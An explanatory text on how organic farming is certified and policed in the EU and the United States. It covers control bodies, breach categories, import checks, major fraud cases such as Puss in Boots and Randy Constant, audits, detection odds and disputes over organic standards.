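If the farmer learns of the result first, they must set the barley aside, stop using it as organic feed and look for an explanation. For bought grain, they first check whether the label, delivery papers and supplier's certificate match. Unless the farmer can rule out a breach, they must immediately inform the control body or the authority.

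An official investigation follows, and in the meantime nobody may sell the barley as organic or use it in organic production. The investigators identify the lot and find out where it is, how much of the substance it contains, whether the sample was taken before or after the harvest, and whether other businesses are affected. They must reach a conclusion about the source and cause, and the farmer can comment on the results.

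The barley loses its organic status if the farmer used the weedkiller, failed to take proper precautions or ignored an earlier instruction to fix a problem. If the spray drifted from next door despite reasonable precautions, the barley can still count as organic despite the residue. This is consistent with a process standard, under which the outcome depends on what the farmer did and the residue is evidence of that.

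The EU has no general residue level above which food automatically loses its organic status. Member states that already had such a limit may keep it for now, but they cannot use it to block organic food from other member states if that food meets the regulation. The same barley may therefore keep its organic status in one country and lose it in another.

Investigators have no fixed deadline, but they must finish within a reasonable time, taking into account how long the product keeps. During a temporary ban, a farmer can store barley in a silo for some weeks but will often have to sell fresh milk as conventional, even if the investigation later clears the farm.

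### From a correction to a criminal case

Before 2023, member states punished similar breaches very differently. Each country must now have a catalogue that classifies breaches as minor, major or critical and sets out the consequences of each. The European Commission supplied a model catalogue, which countries may adapt.

- **Minor:** The breach does not affect the organic status of the product. An example would be a missing diagnosis in the treatment records when everything else shows that the farmer waited long enough before selling the milk. The farmer submits a plan to correct the problem by a deadline.
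- **Major:** The breach affects the product, but the control body can still trace it, or the farmer has left a minor breach uncorrected for too long. If milk from a treated cow went into the tank too early, the whole batch loses the organic label. The control body can also narrow the certificate or require a new conversion period.
- **Critical:** Nobody can trace the affected product any more, or the farmer has repeatedly failed to correct earlier breaches. The control body can suspend or withdraw the certificate, and the farmer may have to stop selling organic products for a set period.

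For an honest farmer with a large loan, a new conversion period may hurt more than a fine, because the farmer could spend two more years paying organic costs while selling at conventional prices.

All of these measures concern the right to use the word "organic". Punishment in the ordinary sense, such as a fine or prison term, comes from the state. The regulation requires member states to have sanctions against fraudulent labelling but lets them set the fines and any prison terms, so the same fraud can carry different penalties in different countries. The EU's general law on food controls, Regulation 2017/625, adds that fines for fraud must reflect at least the economic advantage the fraudster gained or, where appropriate, a percentage of turnover. If a control body suspects that a farmer has knowingly sold conventional milk as organic, it reports this to the authority, and police and prosecutors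 may take over under national criminal law.

### Who inspects the inspectors

A national accreditation body accredits the control body to ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for certifiers cited in the organic regulation. IFOAM once had an important role in accrediting organic certifiers, but EU law does not rely on it.

Before it can start work, an accredited control body must also get the authority's approval for its risk assessment method, its inspection procedure and its list of measures against breaches. The authority then audits the control body every year and exchanges information with the accreditation body.

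Some tasks have to stay with the state. A control body cannot supervise other control bodies, receive farmers' notifications or write the national catalogue of measures. It can permit the use of some non-organic seed, but only the authority can grant other exemptions. This limits the favours a control body could offer to attract clients.

If an audit of a control body finds serious faults, the authority can suspend the body for up to twelve months while it fixes them, or withdraw its approval. A suspended body may not issue new certificates for the work covered by the suspension. The authority then decides whether existing certificates remain valid, so a farmer who has done nothing wrong can lose a certificate because of the control body's failings. Authorities therefore have a reason to hesitate before closing down a large control body, since hundreds of farms might need a new one at the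 same time.

### Who pays

In most member states the farmer pays the control body, although some governments cover part of the fee. In Denmark, where public officials inspect the farms, the state pays. Fees vary with the country, the size of the farm and the number of activities. An ordinary family farm typically pays a few hundred euros a year, and a large or complicated farm can pay well over a thousand.

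The certification fee is only a small part of the cost of complying. *The cost of being organic* (Garrone, 2026) reports that organic producers spend between 5% and 20% of their turnover on regulatory compliance. The figure comes from work by the research institute FiBL and by IFOAM Organics Europe, which represents the sector and wants lighter rules. For a dairy farm with a turnover of 200,000 euros, it would mean at least 10,000 euros a year, many times a typical inspection bill.

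Fixed costs are hardest for small businesses to bear. Member states may therefore exempt shops from certification if they sell loose organic food directly to consumers and sell no more than 5,000 kg or 20,000 euros' worth a year, or if certification would cost more than 2% of those sales. Farmers cannot use this exemption because it excludes anyone who produces the food. On 24 November 2026 the European Parliament voted to double the limits to 10,000 kg and 40,000 euros, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens organic logo rules for imports, doubles exemptions for small sellers* (2026). The change then still needed the Council's formal approval.

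### Certifying farmers in groups

Separate certification makes little sense for a coffee grower with two hectares and a few hundred euros of income. Such farmers can form a group and share one certificate. Hundreds of thousands of smallholders reach organic markets this way, according to the Fair Trade Advocacy Office's *Organic Regulation deal gives certainty to Fair Trade producers* (2026).

A farmer can join a group if they have generally no more than five hectares of land, or if their organic sales are low and certification would cost more than 2% of their turnover. The sixty-cow farm is far too big to qualify. The group must be a legal entity with at most 2,000 members who farm near one another and sell their produce jointly.

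The group runs its own control system. It appoints a manager and inspectors, who may themselves be members, and the inspectors visit every member once a year. These are first-party checks. The control body examines the system and watches the internal inspectors at work. It must also revisit at least 5% of the members, and no fewer than ten unless the group is smaller than that, and take samples from at least 2%. In a cooperative of 1,500 growers, that means visiting at least 75 farms a year and taking samples from at least 30.

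This is cheap, but it depends on neighbours reporting neighbours. Shared liability is meant to give them a reason to do so. If the internal inspectors miss or ignore breaches seriously enough to put the products' organic status in doubt, the control body must withdraw the whole group's certificate, even though some members followed every rule. A large difference between the internal and outside inspectors' findings counts as a fault in itself.

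The limit of 2,000 members caused trouble abroad, where some groups were much larger and had until January 2025 to split. The 2026 amendment also revises the conditions for joining a group. The Fair Trade Advocacy Office welcomed the deal but asked for conditions that are simple to apply.

### Imports and TRACES

The dairy farmer may also buy organic soya meal from another continent, where EU authorities cannot routinely send inspectors. The check then depends on a control body that the European Commission has recognised for the producing country. EU rules, published on EUR-Lex, require these bodies to report on their work to the Commission every year.

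Every shipment needs a certificate of inspection in TRACES, the EU's online system for trade in food, plants and animals. The control body in the exporting country checks the shipment and issues the certificate before the goods leave. The import rules on EUR-Lex (2022) require the importer to announce the arrival to the authority and to its own control body. Border officials then check the documents, and sometimes the goods, and endorse the certificate. The soya cannot enter the EU market as organic without that endorsement. The Commission also lists high-risk products from particular countries, and these products need closer checks.

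The import certificate covers one shipment, while the dairy farmer's certificate covers a business for a whole period. Having each shipment's quantity on record at the border makes it harder to sell the same organic tonne twice. But officials in Rotterdam still have to trust someone else's inspection of a farm thousands of kilometres away.

Products from countries whose rules the EU recognises as equivalent must meet the exporting country's standards. Eleven countries have this recognition, including the United States, Canada and Argentina, according to The Brussels Times' *European 'organic' logo subject to new requirements for imported products* (2026). In October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that equivalence alone did not entitle their products to carry the EU logo. Under the amendment, they may carry it if they also meet certain requirements that apply to EU producers. The deal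 extends the recognition until 2036, according to the Fair Trade Advocacy Office.

### How the United States does it

The American system is mostly similar to the EU's. Private and state certifiers inspect each farm every year, and the Department of Agriculture itself accredits the certifiers. Certifiers must take samples from at least 5% of their clients a year, as in the EU, but the minimum for unannounced visits is also 5%, which is lower than the EU's.

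Some of the farming rules are stricter. Land needs three years without prohibited substances, and a cow that receives antibiotics can never give organic milk again. The Americans also treat residues differently. If a crop contains more than 5% of the legal limit for a pesticide in ordinary food, nobody may sell it as organic, even if the farmer did nothing wrong. This rule is clear to buyers and officials don't have to argue about blame, but a farmer can lose organic sales because of a careless neighbour.

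Until recently, many brokers and traders who bought and sold organic goods without processing them needed no certificate, which left gaps in the records. The department closed most of these gaps with its Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule, published in January 2023 and applied since March 2024. Most brokers and traders now need certification, every organic import needs an electronic certificate, and businesses must have a written plan to prevent fraud. Inspectors must trace products back through the records and compare quantities at each yearly inspection, much as they do in Europe.

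A certifier that finds a breach notifies the farmer and gives them a chance to correct the problem. If the farmer does not, the certifier can propose to suspend or revoke the certificate, and revocation normally bars the farmer from certification for five years. Anyone who knowingly sells food falsely labelled as organic also faces a civil penalty, which the department can seek without a criminal trial. Congress set the maximum at 10,000 dollars per violation in 1990, and inflation adjustments have since raised it above 20,000. That may be a small sum for a trader with a shipload of falsely labelled maize, so in the largest cases prosecutors bring criminal charges such as wire fraud, which carry long prison sentences.

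## How much organic fraud gets through, and who finds it?

Nobody has measured how much organic fraud goes undetected. Beate Huber of the research institute FiBL, writing in *European Organic Regulations (EC) No 834/2007, 889/2008 and 1235/2008* (edited by Szeremeta, Ball and colleagues, 2012), puts reported fraud and serious irregularities at no more than 1–2% of organic businesses. Counting every irregularity, including poor paperwork, raises the figure to 5–10%. Both figures depend on how hard inspectors look. In 2009 one European control body suspended or withdrew 0.38 certificates per 1,000 clients, while another, in a different country, suspended or withdrew 5.26. The gap may mean that the second had far more dishonest clients or that the first was far more lenient.

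Residue tests give another rough estimate. Between 2013 and 2015, laboratories found measurable pesticide residues in 44% of conventional food samples in Europe and 6.5% of organic ones. If all the residues in organic samples came from relabelled conventional food, and that food had residues as often as other conventional food, about 15% of the organic samples would have been fake. The true share is probably much lower, since spray drift and permitted substances also leave residues. But the calculation misses fraud involving conventional grain without measurable residues, and the largest European organic fraud on record involved such grain.

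### Puss in Boots

In December 2011 the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's police force for tax and financial crime, announced the results of an investigation called "Gatto con gli stivali" (Puss in Boots). It centred on Sunnyland, a trading company in Verona. Fabrizio Piva of FederBio, the umbrella body of Italian organic farming, describes the scheme in the collection by Szeremeta and colleagues. Nearly all the goods came from Romania with false organic certificates. Most went to buyers across Europe without passing through Italy, and Sunnyland just issued new invoices for them. The group also used false invoices to cheat the tax authorities.

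Blitz Quotidiano reported six arrests and more than 200 million euros in false invoices; Piva counts seven arrests and 21 other companies under investigation. Greenreport's *Frode nel biologico, FederBio si è costituita parte civile* (2012) reports that, according to the police, the traders had quadrupled their earnings and passed off millions of quintals (one quintal is 100 kg) of produce as organic. Press reports give both 700,000 tonnes and 2,500 tonnes as the amount seized. The larger figure is probably what the group sold, since it equals 7 million quintals. Blitz Quotidiano also reported that a later tax audit of one company in the case found about 35 million euros hidden from tax and more than 2 million in VAT fraud.

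Piva dates the fraud from 2007 to early 2011. It may have lasted longer, because Corriere Ortofrutticolo's *Mega truffa bio, bloccata in ritardo, ma perchè?* (2012) says that false goods kept circulating until early December 2011. In May 2012 four defendants accepted plea deals with prison terms ranging from two years to three years and four months. A fifth received a suspended three-month sentence, and the trial of others continued.

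Certifiers noticed the forgeries first, because some of the false certificates carried their names. One sent the agriculture ministry's anti-fraud office a detailed warning dated 20 September 2010. Others sent warnings in October, and in January 2011 they named Sunnyland, according to Teatro Naturale's *Il mondo bio ha una voce sola* (2012). The ministry did not stop the trade. The scheme collapsed when the finance police audited Sunnyland's taxes, and the arrests came more than fourteen months after the September warning.

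The yearly inspection failed here because the cheating did not happen on the farms that inspectors visited. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2014) notes that the fraud involved traders who sold conventional goods with import certificates. An inspector at an Italian feed mill would have found an invoice, a delivery note and a certificate that all matched. To discover that the certificate was false, the inspector would have had to ask the body named on it, often in another country, and Huber reports that certifiers often got no reply to such requests. A laboratory test would not have helped either if, as certifiers suspected, the grain was conventional but free of banned residues.

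The people arrested also included two employees of an Italian certification body, which had dismissed them in the summer of 2010.

Italian police have since uncovered similar schemes. In 2013, tax police in Pesaro and the ministry's fraud inspectors seized more than 1,500 tonnes of soya, maize, wheat and linseed in Operation Green War. The crops contained pesticides or genetically modified material, yet had organic certificates from two specialist firms, according to Il Messaggero (2013). L'Indipendente's *È stata scoperta una maxi frode sul cibo biologico* (2023) reports that finance police in Caserta and the same inspectorate acted that year against seven people suspected of selling huge quantities of falsely labelled organic food between 2016 and 2022. Tax police are often involved in these cases because anyone who sells conventional grain as organic has to explain the extra money in the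 accounts, and often does so with false invoices.

### Randy Constant's grain

Randy Constant, a farmer from Chillicothe, Missouri, carried out the largest known organic fraud in the United States without forged foreign certificates. Between 2010 and 2017, he sold more than $142 million of grain as organic through Jericho Solutions, a brokerage he ran in Iowa. Most of it was not organic. Prosecutors estimated that his 2016 sales equalled about 7% of the organic maize and 8% of the organic soya beans grown in the country. Much of the grain was fed to chickens and cattle, so the fraud also undermined the organic claim on meat from farmers who had followed every other rule.

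Constant had valid certificates for organic fields, but he passed off conventional grain as their harvest or mixed it with organic grain. An inspector could walk the fields and find nothing wrong, and a buyer who asked for a certificate received a valid one. The certificate covered a business and its land but did not limit how many tonnes Constant could sell under it.

Comparing Constant's land with his sales should have raised questions. His sales averaged about $20 million a year. If he had sold only maize at $10 a bushel, that would be two million bushels. At 120 bushels an acre, growing that much would have required nearly 17,000 acres of organic land. But an inspector needs the seller's total sales to do this calculation, and Constant bought from other growers and sold to many customers, so any single sale could look plausible.

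People in the grain trade had doubts about Constant years before he was charged. The FBI and the Department of Agriculture's inspector general eventually built the criminal case. Constant pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2018, and in August 2019 a judge sentenced him to ten years and two months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $128 million. He died a few days later. Four farmers who had worked with him received sentences of three months to two years.

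### Following the paper trail

These cases came to light because someone followed up a suspicion. The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends money and runs programmes, tried a more systematic approach. It bought organic products and asked national authorities to trace each one back to the farm and provide a valid certificate for every business along the way.

The European Court of Auditors' *Audit of the control system governing the production, processing, distribution and imports* (2012) covers 85 products. The authorities could not trace 40% of them to a producer within three months, and 32% were still untraced after six months. One product, a bag of organic flour, had false certificates linked to a larger investigation made public at the end of 2011, very probably Puss in Boots. One fake in 85 is consistent with Huber's estimate, but also with a true rate anywhere from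 almost zero to 6%, and the auditors did not select the products to estimate fraud.

The auditors repeated the exercise with 105 products in *The control system for organic products has improved, but some challenges remain* (2019). The table gives the share of products for which the authorities supplied complete information.

| Businesses in the supply chain | 2012 report | 2019 report |
|---|---|---|
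| All in one member state | 68% | 83% |
| In different member states | 38% | 71% |
| At least one outside the EU | 62% | 58% |

An incomplete trail means that nobody could confirm the organic claim when asked. It doesn't prove fraud, since an honest trader can lose a document or an authority can be slow to answer. Traceability improved a lot inside the EU, especially for goods that crossed an internal border. It didn't improve for imports, where the small fall could easily be chance.

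The auditors' examples show how weak the paperwork for some imports was. One certificate covered 25 production and processing sites in Turkey, Ethiopia, Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The eight-page inspection report behind it did not give the dates of the visits or describe the checks at each site. In another case, wheat from Kazakhstan should have had extra laboratory tests on arrival, but it had travelled through Turkey, the control body listed Turkey as its origin, and British officials let it in untested.

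The 2012 audit also found weaknesses in the inspections. Seven of the twelve control bodies visited ignored the risks of a client's type of business when they chose whom to inspect again, and only four had rules for rotating inspectors. Penalties also varied between countries. A farmer who sold milk or meat too soon after treating an animal could lose the organic label in Italy but get a warning in France. The European Commission, which was supposed to supervise the national systems, had not audited them for about ten years.

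By 2019 the Commission had resumed its audits, and most of the earlier problems were smaller. But it still took an average of 38 days after a breach was discovered to enter it in the EU's alert system, and shops could go on selling the rest of the batch as organic during that time. The Court's next report on organic farming, in 2024, covered subsidies and strategy and did not repeat the tracing exercise.

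### The odds of catching a cheat

Suppose a control body samples a random 5% of its clients each year, and testing detects 60% of the cheats sampled. The chance that sampling catches a particular cheat in a given year is 0.05 × 0.60, or 3%. The chance of escaping ten years in a row is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, so sampling catches only about 26% of such cheats over a decade.

Control bodies do better than this if they choose carefully whom to sample. But 60% is generous for a residue test. Modern pesticides break down quickly, and the Court of Auditors noted in 2012 that most applications leave no detectable trace in the final product. Leaves and soil often give better evidence than the harvested crop, and far better evidence than processed products such as jam.

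Other checks add to the odds. Nobody has measured how often they work, so the next figures are only illustrative. Suppose that the yearly visit has a 10% chance of exposing the cheat, the check of the accounts another 10%, and outside leads, such as a neighbour's complaint or a tax audit, 5%. If each works independently of the others, the chances build up like this:

| Checks in use | Caught within a year | Caught within ten years |
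|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 3% | 26% |
| Sampling and visit | 13% | 74% |
| Sampling, visit and accounts | 21% | 91% |
| All of these and outside leads | 25% | 95% |

Several mediocre checks together can therefore be quite effective, and the average cheat would last about four years rather than thirty-three. But this estimate assumes that the checks fail independently. If a trader buys residue-free grain and has forged papers good enough to satisfy both the visiting inspector and whoever checks the accounts, the first three checks fail together. That leaves only the 5% annual chance of an outside lead, and the trader has a 60% chance of still operating after ten years. The Puss in Boots fraud was close to this case.

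An account check becomes independent again when the inspector can compare the trader's papers with records the trader does not control. A forger who invents a certificate for 1,000 tonnes of wheat cannot easily invent a farm whose control body has recorded a harvest that large. In 2014 the Commission listed the lack of such a check as a gap, because certificates gave no way to verify, at the time of a sale, whether a farm was selling more than it could grow.

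The chance of being caught also affects how large a fine must be to deter fraud. A fine that only takes back the profit, the minimum in EU food law, does not deter a trader who has a fair chance of escaping it. If the chance of being caught is 25%, the fine would have to be about four times the profit before a trader who considers only money would expect to lose by cheating.

### Choosing whom to inspect

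If most clients are honest, giving all of them the same yearly visit wastes much of the inspectors' time. CERTCOST, an EU-funded research project involving eleven institutions from 2008 to 2011, studied whether inspectors could better target the clients most likely to break the rules. *The European regulatory framework and its implementation* (ed. Padel, 2010), the project's early review of the rules, criticised the control system for taking little account of risk and for uneven supervision of competing control bodies.

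The project's researchers then tested statistical models on control bodies' records. Most clearly, they found that businesses with past irregularities were more likely to have new ones. Beyond that, they found no set of risk factors that held for every country and control body. Stephan Dabbert of the University of Hohenheim, who summarised the recommendations, acknowledged that the models were still a scientific exercise and that control bodies lacked the data to use them at reasonable cost.

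Dabbert recommended that control bodies weigh the damage a breach could do as well as its likelihood. A large grain trader with a small chance of cheating may deserve more attention than a vegetable grower who often forgets to file receipts. The project also proposed fewer visits for businesses with a long clean record. The Commission took up that idea in 2014, although 57% of respondents to its public consultation wanted to keep the yearly inspection. A later rule adopted a cautious version, letting low-risk farms go up to 24 months between visits.

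Records of past irregularities contain only the cheating and mistakes that inspectors found, so a model trained on them will be best at finding more of the same. Inspectors who rely on it may keep returning to disorganised farmers and miss traders with perfect forged papers. Other proposals don't depend on a trader's record. Alexander Beck, who managed a German association of organic food producers, wanted electronic certificates that show a business's current status. Huber wanted certifiers to answer one another's requests and to publish what they certify in databases.

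Money was a fairly small obstacle. CERTCOST estimated that the whole certification system cost 70 to 110 million euros in 2008, when the European organic market was worth 18 billion. That is about half a cent for every euro shoppers spent.

### What legal force changed

A private association can expel a member and withdraw its logo, but it cannot search an office, seize bank records or send anyone to prison. In both large cases, certifiers or traders had suspicions, but nothing came of them until investigators with such powers got involved. The law also let officials trace goods through companies that had never joined an organic association.

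The scandal and the audit of 2012 led the EU to tighten its rules. A 2013 reform introduced the minimum rates for samples, extra visits and unannounced controls, and the national catalogues of breaches. Since October 2017 every imported consignment has needed an electronic certificate, which is much harder to forge than a paper one. Member states must report breaches to one another through a common system. In 2017 they answered 85% of its queries within the 30-day limit, up from 60% in 2016.

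But legal powers work only if officials use them well. Italian certifiers gave the ministry the evidence in 2010, and the ministry did not act on it. The Commission could remove a control body abroad from its approved list, but by 2019 such decisions took four months on average to take effect, and the body could keep issuing certificates in the meantime. By the end of 2018, the Commission had audited only 17 of the 57 control bodies it had approved outside the EU.

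The law also left most certifiers dependent on fees from the businesses they inspect. Beck wanted to reduce this dependence, and a Belgian control body asked the Commission for regulated fees, so that certifiers could not compete by charging less and inspecting less. It is also hard to hold certifiers responsible for what they miss. Most member states could penalize a careless control body only by closing it, which was usually out of proportion, so they rarely did. Huber also warned that a control body punished for having a fraudulent client may hide the next one.

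## What changed for the organic movement once governments set the standard?

Arcuri's central hypothesis is that publicization both empowers and contains private associations. They gain power because the state now protects and promotes what they used to defend alone, but they are contained because they no longer set the minimum standard. Arcuri looked for both effects in the powers that private regulators kept and in the quality of the standards, and compared the EU with the United States.

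*Disaggregating public‐private governance interactions*, an article on the EU's policies for organic farming and biofuels, distinguishes four areas in which a government can intervene in a private standard: its content, the procedures around it, the labels that tell buyers about it and the rewards for complying. The article finds that relations between public and private bodies differed across these areas and changed over time, and that lobbying by private bodies affected the outcome. Organic associations gained mostly from labels and rewards, and lost mostly on content and procedures.

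### A protected word and public money

Before organic laws, an association could protect its own logo as a trademark, but it could not easily stop other sellers from printing "organic" on ordinary carrots. Laws against misleading advertising helped only if someone could show what shoppers understood by the word. The 1991 regulation settled the meaning, and EU law now reserves "organic", its equivalents in other EU languages and short forms such as "bio" and "eco" for food that meets the rules. An official who doubts a label can ask for the certificate instead of arguing about what shoppers believe.

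The definition also made subsidies possible, since a ministry can't pay farmers for being organic until it can tell which ones are. Padel, Röcklinsberg and Schmid (2009), in *The implementation of organic principles and values in the European Regulation*, note that the 1991 regulation paved the way for including organic farming in the EU's environmental payments to farmers. The European Commission's *Organic rulebook fit for the future* (2025) puts the support for organic farming in current farm-policy plans at about 19 billion euros, with an average of 148 euros per organic hectare a year. At that rate, a 50-hectare dairy farm would get about 7,400 euros a year. This is many times a typical inspection fee, but less than the 10,000 euros or more that full compliance may cost a farm with a turnover of 200,000 euros.

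Legal status has also brought smaller privileges. Organic farmers automatically count as meeting several of the environmental conditions attached to ordinary farm subsidies. *EU Public Procurement Act recognises the role of organic food* (Bio Eco Actual, September 2026) reported that the proposed law on public purchasing explicitly mentions organic products, which could help farmers sell to schools and hospitals.

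The organic market has grown a great deal. About 17 million hectares, or 11% of EU farmland, are now organic, and retail sales have more than doubled in a decade to over 45 billion euros. The EU has more than 381,000 organic farmers, 30% more than in 2018. Nobody can say how much of this growth the law caused. Demand was already rising before 1991, which was one reason ministers acted, and subsidies would have attracted some farmers even without a well-known logo. Growth has also fallen far short of official hopes. The EU wants a quarter of its farmland to be organic by 2030, according to the Council of the EU's *Organic farming* (2026), so the organic area would have to more than double in about four years.

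### Who may define and check organic farming

IFOAM's members still vote on what organic farming means. In 2005 they adopted four principles of health, ecology, fairness and care, but the vote didn't change anyone's legal duties. A European association can ask more of its members than the law does, but it can't offer them its own version of "organic" that relaxes some legal rules and adds others.

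The movement can't choose a different way of checking farms, either. Nature et Progrès, one of IFOAM's five founders, began with farmers who inspected one another, and it still relies on visits by fellow farmers and consumers. Its members need a separate official certificate to call their food organic. IFOAM began to promote such schemes in 2009, under the name "participatory guarantee systems", because many smallholders can't afford an outside inspector. Fouilleux and Loconto found them in 38 countries, with state support in Bolivia, Brazil and India. The main importing countries don't accept these schemes, so they serve mostly local markets.

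IFOAM also lost influence over accreditation. In 1997 it created the International Organic Accreditation Service (IOAS), a US-based non-profit, to accredit organic certifiers worldwide against IFOAM's norms. IFOAM wanted to help certifiers trust one another's work and to keep a role for the private sector as government rules multiplied. It made the IOAS separate so that the body that wrote the standard would not also accredit the certifiers.

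An EU regulation of 2008 excluded IOAS, which represents no state, from the official system by giving each member state a single national accreditation body with public authority. It also barred these bodies from competing with one another. IOAS tried repeatedly to join the International Accreditation Forum, which the Global Accreditation Cooperation has since replaced. The forum had refused every application by the time Fouilleux and Loconto finished their research in 2015, because the EU held that accreditors need a legal mandate from a state. Some national accreditors had also threatened to sue.

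The EU had a respectable reason for this, because accreditors that compete for certifiers' fees have the same incentive to be lenient as certifiers that compete for farmers. But the rule did not end competition outside Europe, where Germany's national accreditor was accrediting organic certifiers in Peru, Argentina, Egypt, Mexico and India. Unlike the EU, Canada delegated accreditation under its own organic law to IOAS, so a state can write the standard and still let the movement's accreditor supervise certifiers.

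### From principles to checklists

Fouilleux and Loconto argue that the organic movement also changed how it thinks. Between 2011 and 2015 they interviewed 16 people from IFOAM and its members, accreditation bodies and UN agencies, among others. They observed 25 international conferences, followed specialist email lists and analysed the published standards.

The earliest organic standards read more like recommendations, and they spread knowledge and gave farmers a common identity. In the 1990s the texts became longer and more detailed so that inspectors could use them. People in the movement then spent more of their time on how to align standards, recognise certificates and remove barriers to trade. They gave less attention to questions that nobody could turn into an auditable rule, such as who should own land or how far food should travel.

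Certifiers also expanded beyond organic farming. Activists in French organic farming founded an association of advisers in 1978, and it began inspecting farms for Nature et Progrès in 1981. The certification company Ecocert grew out of it in 1991. By the mid-2010s Ecocert worked in more than 80 countries and also certified textiles, forests and carbon credits. One IFOAM employee told researchers, "We sold our soul to the devil long ago with certification." Some IFOAM members wanted to limit IFOAM accreditation to certifiers that did most of their work in organic farming. The board refused, partly because farmers often need several certificates and save money by getting them from one company.

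This evidence comes mostly from people who work in standards organisations and attend their conferences. It is good evidence of what those organisations discuss, but it can't show whether farmers began to farm differently.

Padel and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared IFOAM's principles with the regulation itself. The law's production rules concentrated on what was easy to write down and audit, especially which substances a farmer could use. An inspector could look for an invoice for a banned fertiliser, but had no agreed measure in the regulation for judging whether a farm recycled enough of its nutrients. The objectives and principles of the 2007 rewrite included many ecological values but, like most private organic standards, very little about working conditions or farmers' incomes.

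### Has organic farming become conventional?

In 1997 the researchers Daniel Buck, Christina Getz and Julie Guthman described how large companies were moving into the most profitable parts of organic vegetable production in California. Their work led to the "conventionalization" thesis that organic farming is turning into a slightly modified version of the farming it was meant to replace. A grower can follow every rule by replacing synthetic inputs with permitted ones, and still grow a few crops on a large scale for distant supermarkets. If such growers produce more cheaply, others have to copy them or find customers who will pay extra for the difference. Guthman later argued that agribusiness had also influenced the rules.

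Some European farms fit this description. In a survey of 550 organic farms in eleven countries, cited by Padel and colleagues, only 16% of farmers described their farms as mixed, although combining crops and animals is central to the idea of a farm that feeds its own soil. Danish organic livestock was concentrated on the mainland and organic crops on the islands, so crop farmers used manure from conventional farms. Dutch organic crop farmers got up to 75% of their nitrogen from non-organic sources. The EU's limit of 170 kg of nitrogen per hectare did not prevent this, because it covered only manure and farmers could add other fertilisers.

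Defenders have several replies. A farm may specialise because of its location, since a hill farm with poor soil can do little except graze animals. Ika Darnhofer and colleagues argued in 2010 that size and specialisation are poor evidence, and that researchers should compare what farmers do with organic principles. Organic inputs are also expensive, which discourages farmers from relying on them. Some rules have also become stricter since the 1980s, as those on livestock did in 1999.

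The reply about stricter rules is only partly convincing. The EU set out in 1999 to require entirely organic feed, but farmers can still give pigs and poultry some non-organic protein feed. Padel and colleagues call their own evidence on farm practice very limited, and most of it is now about twenty years old. It shows intensive methods in some branches, particularly Dutch pig and poultry farming, but does not show that organic farming as a whole has become intensive.

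The disagreement is partly about what the movement was for. People who mainly want fewer synthetic pesticides will see 17 million organic hectares as a success, even if many of the farms are large and specialised, while those who wanted local markets and a different rural economy will be disappointed.

### Private labels above the legal minimum

European associations kept the power to set stricter requirements for their private labels than the law does. EU law forbids authorities and control bodies from keeping another member state's certified organic food off the market because of how it was produced, but it does not oblige an association to let that food carry its trademark.

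Padel and colleagues found that standards from countries with a long organic tradition, such as Austria, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland and Britain, differed most from the old EU regulation, with more than thirty differences in each case. Many of the differing rules limited intensive methods. Bioland, a German association, caps nitrogen from manure and purchased fertiliser combined at 112 kg per hectare. Some associations also want farmers to grow more of their own feed.

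Private labels thus let associations try out rules that legislators might later adopt. Padel and colleagues recommended such a step for fertilisers, with a legal limit on everything brought in from outside the farm. Meanwhile, the stricter rules bind only the farmers who join, and those farmers need buyers who know why the private label is worth paying extra for.

### American disputes over soil and hens

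In the United States, the federal standard works more like a ceiling for certifiers. A certifier may offer its own seal, but it can't require additional farming practices as a condition of using it. A state may set stricter requirements if the Secretary of Agriculture approves them. Farmers who want to promise more have to use a separate label that isn't part of their organic certification. When the Department of Agriculture makes an unpopular decision about what the standard requires, certifiers can't keep holding their clients to the older, stricter rule.

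The most bitter of these disputes was over hydroponics. Hydroponic growers feed plants with nutrients dissolved in water, often without any soil. Supporters say this saves water and land and can be done without prohibited pesticides. Opponents point out that organic farming began as a way of caring for soil. In 2010 the National Organic Standards Board recommended excluding soilless production, but the department never wrote the recommendation into its rules, and some certifiers kept approving hydroponic farms. But in 2017 the board rejected a ban by eight votes to seven. The campaign group Center for Food Safety and several organic farms then sued. They lost in 2021 and again on appeal in 2022, because the courts found the department's reading of the 1990 Act reasonable.

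A group of farmers responded by starting the Real Organic Project, a label for farms that already have federal certification, grow in soil and keep animals on pasture. Its role is roughly that of Bioland in Germany, but the American farmers had to create a new label after losing the argument over the word "organic".

The dispute over hens began in 2002, when a Massachusetts certifier refused to certify an egg producer whose only outdoor space was enclosed porches. The department overruled the certifier. Large egg farms could then keep many thousands of "organic" hens that never walked on the ground, and they undercut farmers who gave their birds pasture. In January 2017, the Obama administration's department published a rule that would have ended the practice. The Trump administration withdrew it in 2018, arguing that the Act did not give the department that power over animal welfare. Tens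 of thousands of people sent comments, nearly all of them opposing the withdrawal. A similar public response had saved the organic definition after the 1997 draft rule, but it did not stop the withdrawal in 2018.

The Biden administration issued a new rule in November 2023 that did not count enclosed porches as outdoor space. Its deadline for existing egg farms to provide the required outdoor space is January 2029, 27 years after the certifier in Massachusetts turned the farm away.

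### The Herbaria judgment and the amendment of 2026

The most recent change to EU organic law began with a dispute over a drink that Herbaria, a Bavarian company, made from organic fruit juices and herbs with added vitamins and iron. In 2012 the Bavarian authorities told Herbaria to remove the organic claims, because EU rules allow such additions to ordinary organic food only where another law requires them. Herbaria objected that comparable American drinks carried the EU logo, since the EU recognised American organic rules as equivalent.

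The case went to the EU's Court of Justice twice. On 4 October 2024, in case C-240/23, the judges agreed that the treatment was unequal, but they removed the inequality by ruling that imports produced under rules merely equivalent to the EU's could not carry the EU logo or, in principle, even words such as "organic". These imports could still carry their home country's logo, even if it contained the word "organic".

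This was a problem for exporters in recognised countries that have no organic logo, because they would have had no way to tell European shoppers that their food was organic. The EU's recognition of eleven countries was also due to expire on 31 December 2026, and talks on the trade agreements meant to replace it had not finished.

The European Commission proposed an amendment on 16 December 2025, more than fourteen months after the judgment. The amendment would let imports from the eleven countries use the word "organic", allow the EU logo on imports that met additional requirements, and extend recognition to the end of 2036. The Commission had held several meetings with national experts and organic groups. A four-week public call for evidence drew 720 submissions, 45% of them from individual citizens and less than 3% from non-governmental organisations. The Commission did not assess the amendment's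 impact because it lacked time.

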